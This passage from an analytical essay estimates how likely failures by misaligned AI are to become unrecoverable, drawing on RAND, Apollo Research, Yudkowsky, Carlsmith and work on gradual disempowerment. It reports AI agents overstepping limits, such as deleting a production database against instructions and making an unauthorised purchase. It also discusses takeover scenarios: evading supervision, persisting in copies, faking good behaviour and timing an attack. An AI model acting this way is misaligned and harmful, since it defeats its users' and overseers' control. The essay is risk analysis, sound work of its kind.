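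The need to operate without people matters especially for conditional lethality. An AI that had deliberately killed a large share of humanity would already have shown that it could cause enormous physical harm and overcome or avoid human opposition. But the RAND researchers expect that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down once enough people had died, so an AI might disable itself before reaching the isolated survivors. An asteroid doesn't depend on its victims, so an agent is less dangerous than an asteroid in this respect until automation is much more complete.

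The results for the separate methods may still be too reassuring. The RAND report accepts that an attacker could combine them, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. These methods also require an AI that intends to cause extinction, whereas the industrial expansion that Greenblatt and Soares worry about could kill people as a side effect.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that a superintelligent AI needn't limit itself to three methods that people have thought of. This is a fair criticism of any claim to have ruled extinction out. But it doesn't show that another method exists, and one reader reasonably asked for an example.

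The group's other, more useful objection is that conquerors rarely need to kill everyone. Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940, which killed about 1,150 people and was followed by the surrender of the Netherlands, a country of 9 million. Once in control, an AI could take as long as it liked to cause extinction. The Dutch regained control of their country within five years with the help of Allied armies, but if an AI controlled the whole world, there would be no outside army to help.

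RAND studied only extinction, while conditional lethality as defined here also includes a permanent loss of control. RAND's findings should therefore lower estimates of extinction much more than estimates of permanent disempowerment.

### Remote people, motives and opposition

Hadshar recounts that some forecasters in the 2022 tournament raised similar doubts about extinction. They thought the logistics would be extremely difficult and noted that millions of people live in very remote places. Others answered that there are many ways an AI might kill people, that it might improve itself until it found new ones, and that it might need to succeed only once.

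The argument about remote people is good evidence against extinction, but much weaker evidence that humanity would recover. An AI might ignore the people in a remote fishing village because they couldn't threaten anything it cared about. For the same reason, they would have little chance of taking back control from the AI.

An agent may have no motive to pursue such people. If it seeks power to achieve some other objective, it has a reason to defeat people who can stop it, but that reason weakens as the survivors become fewer and less able to fight. Finding the last few thousand could use many more resources than leaving them alone. Some forecasters also suggested that AI systems might look for resources in space instead of on Earth. Greenblatt argues that an AI might also have a positive reason to spare people.

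A misaligned agent might have a motive to kill survivors because they might eventually build a rival AI or live on land it would otherwise use. Other forecasters thought an AI might make the Earth uninhabitable while changing its environment for its own purposes, for example by lowering the temperature. This would be more like an asteroid impact, since the AI would not have to hunt for survivors to cause extinction.

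People can also deceive an agent, threaten it, bargain with it or turn other AI systems against it, none of which would work against an asteroid. Several forecasters expected people to defend themselves, and some thought AI might improve security as well as weaken it. Carlsmith likewise expects that by the time dangerous agents exist, people will be much better at detecting and constraining them, partly with the help of AI. He warns against assuming that a system that outperforms people can do anything physically possible.

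Other misaligned systems could also obstruct an agent, lowering the chance that any one system takes over, but this may not help people much. The systems might cooperate, and forecasters in the tournament worried that AI systems fighting over resources could kill people as collateral damage.

### Which differences depend on capability

Hostile intentions do limited harm without the means to carry them out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its own members. It tried to weaponize anthrax and carried out nerve-agent attacks, but ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that those attacks were local. A misaligned agent with similarly destructive aims and limited abilities might also cause a serious but recoverable disaster.

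Resisting clean-up and persisting in copies require the least capability, and computer viruses already do both without planning. These two differences should raise conditional lethality somewhat even for fairly weak agents, because people have more chances to fail at removing them. But a weak agent that survives in a few copies may be only a lasting nuisance, as many computer viruses are.

An agent needs good judgement to adapt to defences and choose the right moment to act. One that overestimates its chances will act too early, and people will probably contain it and learn from the attempt. As agents' judgement improves, they should make fewer failed attempts, and conditional lethality should rise even if the total risk doesn't.

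Blocking recovery permanently requires the most capability, because the agent has to defeat organised opposition, keep its computers and power plants running, and stop people from trying again later. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems unable to cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, escaping supervision, getting into important real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also cites recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously, so some of these abilities may already exist in weaker forms.

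An agent with one of these abilities is likely to have others, which affects how forecasters should use the formula p = c × g × e. An agent that has already defeated a worldwide attempt to stop it is probably also good at interfering with recovery, so a forecaster should choose a much higher conditional lethality than the history of wars and epidemics would suggest. That history is a much better guide if a weak agent has caused a global disaster mainly because vital infrastructure was fragile.

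## Recoverable failures and gradual loss of control

No misaligned agent has yet caused a global disaster, so anyone who wants evidence from experience has to start with much smaller failures. If humanity lost control gradually, there might be no single failure to study.

### Three degrees of loss of control

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort losses of control by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the harm, both by preventing the AI system from doing more and by interrupting what it has already set in motion.

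A deviation, the mildest degree, does limited harm and is easy to contain. A bounded loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, but people eventually manage it. A strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, as when everyone dies. The line between a deviation and a bounded loss is $1.4 billion of damage, based on a threshold the US Department of Homeland Security used in 2011 to identify events of national importance. Carlsmith's trillion-dollar failure is about 700 times larger, but would still be bounded if people eventually contained it.

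Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Only 12 had enough detail to estimate the outcome's monetary cost. Eight of these were bounded and four were strict. The sample includes only scenarios that researchers chose to write about, so the four strict cases don't show that a third of serious losses of control would be unrecoverable. Stix and colleagues also note that extinction is unusually easy to price, so it may be overrepresented among the 12.

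They use the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so no scenario can score high on one and low on the other. The difference between the two matters a lot for conditional lethality. A blackout that costs $100 billion and ends within a week is much less worrying than an equally costly rogue system that nobody can remove. Low persistence also doesn't guarantee recovery. Stix and colleagues compare stopping the harm to halting a row of falling dominoes, which doesn't stand the fallen ones back up.

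Official definitions of loss of control differ on whether it includes cases where people can regain control. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which could include minor incidents. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control. If loss of control is used as an intermediate event, its conditional lethality would therefore be much lower under the first definition than under the second.

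### Two incidents from 2025

Stix and colleagues describe two real incidents, both deviations. In one, a coding agent deleted an entire production database although its user had told it not to change anything. In the other, OpenAI's Operator, an agent that carries out tasks on the web, bought something when its user had asked it only to find the cheapest option. OpenAI had trained Operator to ask permission before making purchases.

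Both incidents mainly bear on the probability that a failure occurs. The first is evidence that an explicit instruction can fail to restrain an AI system, and the second is evidence that training it to ask first can also fail. To estimate a failure rate, we would also need to know how many similar tasks went well.

The incidents provide much less evidence about conditional lethality. People easily regained control of the coding agent, and Stix and colleagues report no resistance from either system. They think some deviations could be early signs of much worse failures, but leave open how to identify them.

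They also distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", in which a system breaks without pursuing an unintended goal. For example, when users asked some older language models about a particular rare string of letters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Since a system that has merely broken won't resist repairs, even a long record of contained malfunctions would be poor evidence that people could recover from a misaligned agent.

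### Repeated failures

A low conditional lethality can still produce a high total risk if failures keep happening. If each of n failures has the same conditional lethality q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is unrecoverable is

1 − (1 − q)^n

For ten failures, each with a 5% chance of being unrecoverable, this is 40%. Here n is the number of failures that would occur if people recovered from each one, since an unrecoverable failure might end the series.

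The table shows how the result changes under other assumptions. All the inputs are illustrative.

| Conditional lethality over ten failures | Chance that at least one is unrecoverable |
|---|---|
| Stays at 5% | 40% |
| Starts at 5% and falls by a fifth after each recovery | 20% |
| Starts at 5% and rises by a quarter after each recovery | 85% |
| Either 0% for every failure or 10% for every failure, with equal probability | 33% |

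In the second row, people learn from each failure and improve their defences. In the third row, AI systems become more capable faster than people learn, and the conditional lethality is 37% by the tenth failure. In the fourth row, the average is still 5%, but the forecaster doesn't know which of two worlds she lives in. The risk is lower than 40% because, in half the cases, every failure is recoverable, however many occur.

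The number of failures and their lethality may also move in opposite directions. Suppose better safeguards prevent eight of the ten failures, but the remaining two come from much more capable systems. If each has a conditional lethality of 20%, the total risk is 36%, slightly lower than before. If each has a conditional lethality of 25%, the total risk is 44%, higher than before. People who saw failures becoming rarer could easily think they were safer in both cases.

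Stix and colleagues argue that once AI systems have enough abilities and access to cause a loss of control, repeated deployment makes one very likely. They call each deployment "a roll of the dice" unless the chance of misalignment or malfunction is exactly zero. But a loss of control can remain unlikely if the risk falls quickly enough from one deployment to the next. If the first deployment carries a 5% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 10% no matter how many deployments follow. The argument is more convincing if competition keeps pushing companies to give AI systems more access, as Stix and colleagues expect. Even then, it is mostly about the chance that a loss of control occurs, since the eventual loss of control could be bounded.

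### What a run of recoveries proves

Recovering from ten serious failures in a row is weaker evidence of low conditional lethality than it may seem. Such a run would happen 60% of the time if conditional lethality were 5%, and 35% of the time if it were 10%. For the forecaster in the table's last row, ten recoveries lower the probability of the dangerous world from 50% to 26%, and her estimate of conditional lethality for the next failure from 5% to 2.6%. The lower estimate assumes that the next failure is like the previous ones.

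People who study past failures also can't observe the cases in which nobody survived. Imagine 1,000 worlds that each face ten failures, any of which might cause extinction. If the conditional lethality is 1%, about 904 worlds survive, and if it is 20%, about 107 do. Historians in every surviving world would find the same record of ten failures without extinction. On one view, they can learn nothing about lethality from this record, because they could never have observed a different one. On another, their survival is evidence of low lethality, because more worlds survive when lethality is low.

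Historians could avoid part of this problem by studying how the recoveries happened. If people contained each failure easily and by several independent methods, that is better evidence that failures can be undone than ten narrow escapes. The problem is also less severe for a permanent loss of control, since people might survive to record it, though too late to use the information.

### The first critical try

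The deeper problem is that later AI systems will differ from earlier ones. In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argues that above some level of intelligence, a misaligned system will kill everyone. He says people can experiment with weaker systems and learn from their mistakes, but have to get alignment right on the "first critical try" at that level. He thinks most of the danger comes from the lack of retries, and that researchers with unlimited retries would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

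His argument implies that conditional lethality is low for failures of systems below the dangerous level and close to 100% above it. Even hundreds of recoveries from weaker systems' failures would then be weak evidence that we could recover from a stronger system's failure, unless the lessons carried over.

Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that they would. Developers can't train a system by letting it take lethal actions and then penalising it, so they have to train it in safe conditions and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to dangerous ones. Some problems may also appear only in powerful systems. A weak system can't realistically overpower its developers, so nobody can observe whether it would if it could. He also expects systems to start faking good behaviour only at a high level of intelligence. If that problem appears at about the median point, about half of the others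 will appear later.

Researchers could try to create these problems early, in a laboratory. But Yudkowsky thinks they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them accurately and find solutions that still worked on much stronger systems.

In a reply quoted in *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Paul Christiano objects that having only one critical try is different from being unable to learn anything before it. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker systems can teach people a lot, so they mainly disagree about how much of those lessons will apply to stronger ones. The AI researcher Sam Marks suggests that systems may begin to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers chances to notice and try again.

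In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, Carlsmith ties a first critical try to the first time, if there is one, that AI systems could kill or disempower everyone if they tried. Reaching that point isn't a failure, because the systems might not try. Needing to succeed the first time is therefore much more worrying if failure is reasonably likely, which Carlsmith thinks may be true of AI.

Carlsmith also argues in the same essay that people might catch and learn from attempts by AI systems to take over. He adds that people sometimes succeed at complex projects on the first try, as with the Moon landing. They usually do this by practising in safer conditions that closely resemble the real ones. The analogy is only partly reassuring, because a misaligned agent, unlike the Moon, might behave differently during testing.

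Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers of early AGI systems make it a top priority to build and test safeguards that let them correct course if they have built or deployed a misaligned model. These tests could provide evidence about conditional lethality without a real disaster. They would be most informative about systems similar to those tested, so they wouldn't fully answer Yudkowsky.

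### How many failures would be large but correctable?

Soares gives another reason not to expect many useful warnings. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that there are few levels of capability at which an AI system could do a trillion dollars of damage but couldn't kill everyone. He thinks small improvements in the quality of thinking can greatly change what it achieves. For example, an AI that gets 90% of the way to designing a microscopic machine doesn't get a machine that is 90% as effective. If capability rises quickly, AI systems could pass through these levels before causing a large, correctable failure.

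*The Problem* offers some support for this by arguing that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists. Human brains could grow only as far as the birth canal allowed, whereas developers can sometimes make an AI system ten times larger by connecting ten times as many chips.

The chance of a warning depends on how long AI systems spend in the band. Suppose they cause an average of one large but correctable failure a year while they are in it. The chance of at least one such failure is then 22% if they stay for three months and 95% if they stay for three years. Faster AI progress makes the shorter period more plausible.

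Carlsmith is less convinced that AI's abilities will jump so suddenly. He points out that aeroplanes in 1903 could fly only hundreds of feet, and it took time before they could cross the Atlantic. He expects developers to spend years working with systems advanced enough to reveal the real alignment problem. He also expects them to deploy AI in limited settings first and withdraw its powers when something goes wrong, so there may be no single moment when they release it and can only hope that it is safe.

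The band may also be wider than Soares suggests because AI systems have uneven abilities. *The Problem* predicts that weaker systems will be superhuman at some things and worse than humans at others. A system could be extremely good at hacking but too bad at long-term planning to keep the power it gained. The damage a system does also depends on its access and on people's defences, and a malfunction can be very expensive at almost any level of capability. These are good reasons to expect some large recoverable failures, but those caused by malfunctions would be the least informative about misaligned agents. Agents good at judging their chances might also wait until they expected to win.

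### Damage that accumulates

All of these arguments assume that people can identify separate failures. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, in which one abrupt event does the permanent damage, from an accumulative one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

Her main example is set in 2040. Disinformation and surveillance have destroyed trust, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and insecure household devices have given attackers new ways into important networks. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, governments can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

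The blackout happens at a specific time, so an analyst could use it as the intermediate event. But its conditional lethality would depend heavily on the preceding decades, since a healthier society might recover from the same attack. Kasirzadeh also allows for temporary recoveries while society as a whole becomes more fragile. Each recovery would look like a success, even as the conditional lethality of the next failure rose, as in the third row of the table above.

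She considers an objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without causing human extinction or a permanent global collapse. She replies that modern societies are much more closely connected, and that Covid-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. This is a good argument that a collapse would spread, but to show that it would be permanent, she would need to explain why survivors couldn't rebuild.

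### Disempowerment without a disaster

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any sudden event. It argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they depend on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, as well as officials and soldiers who can refuse orders. If AI can do all this work better and more cheaply, people would lose that protection.

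People can gradually lose control without any AI system seeking power. Companies and states that keep people in charge may lose to competitors that don't. This could lead to what Barrett and colleagues, citing the International AI Safety Report, call a passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

Kulveit and colleagues think states that live on oil revenue show how this could work, since governments that depend less on taxing their citizens can more easily ignore them. They also think obvious remedies could backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the state for money even though it no longer needed their taxes.

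In the milder version, people remain prosperous but lose their influence. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people can't meet their basic needs. The economy could grow rapidly in either case, so the problem might not show up in ordinary economic statistics beforehand.

The main argument that loss of control would be permanent is that institutions which badly failed people in the past still relied on people to run them, and eventually collapsed if they didn't meet basic needs. Automated institutions could keep going, and automated police and armies could stop a revolution before it began. This makes recovery look very difficult at the end of the process, but the argument applies less to earlier stages, while people still have votes, money and jobs. Kulveit and colleagues believe intervention is still possible, though they think nobody has a concrete,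 plausible plan.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose influence. A large recoverable failure might interrupt that progress if it frightened people into taking back decisions they had delegated. Preventing every visible failure could then raise the risk of a gradual loss of control.

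### Where gradual losses fit in the identity

A gradual loss of control with no intermediate event belongs in the identity's second term, P(U without F), which could be large. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control of the Earth to AGI and die out as a result. This is ten times Carlsmith's original total. But Critch's possible causes of death include armed conflict, so an unknown share of his 50% might involve an event that killed a tenth of humanity and would belong in the first term.

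The second term can also leave out most of the gradual risk. Suppose there is an 80% chance of a large AI failure and, if it happens, a 5% chance that people can't recover from it. There is also a 20% chance that humanity gradually loses control, whether or not the failure happens. P(U given F) is then 24%, because it includes futures in which people recover from the failure and lose control later for other reasons. The second term is only 4%, although the gradual process has a 20% chance of happening. To judge how dangerous the failure itself is, forecasters should ask whether people would recover from it, and estimate later losses of control separately.

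A threshold based on damage also makes it unclear how to classify some futures. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* describes a gradual pathway in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive, without any single responsible agent or defining event. If lost wages count as damage, the total could pass a trillion dollars and move this future from the second term to the first, even though the future itself is the same.

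It may also be impossible to say when a gradual loss became permanent. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" as an open research question. Two forecasters could therefore agree about how much people will delegate to AI by 2100 but disagree about whether the loss of control will be permanent by then.

One solution is to use a milestone instead of a disaster as the intermediate event. For example, forecasters could estimate the chance that workers' share of US national income, which has been about 60% for more than a century, falls below 10% by 2070, and then the chance that people permanently lose control if it does. Reaching the milestone wouldn't necessarily be a failure, since people might live well on other income and keep real political power. The second estimate would depend on what Sienicki and Sienicki call realistic means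 of restoration, such as the ability to replace an AI system or reverse a decision to rely on it. Governments and companies could test these means long before 2070 by periodically taking important decisions back from their AI systems and checking whether people can still make them.
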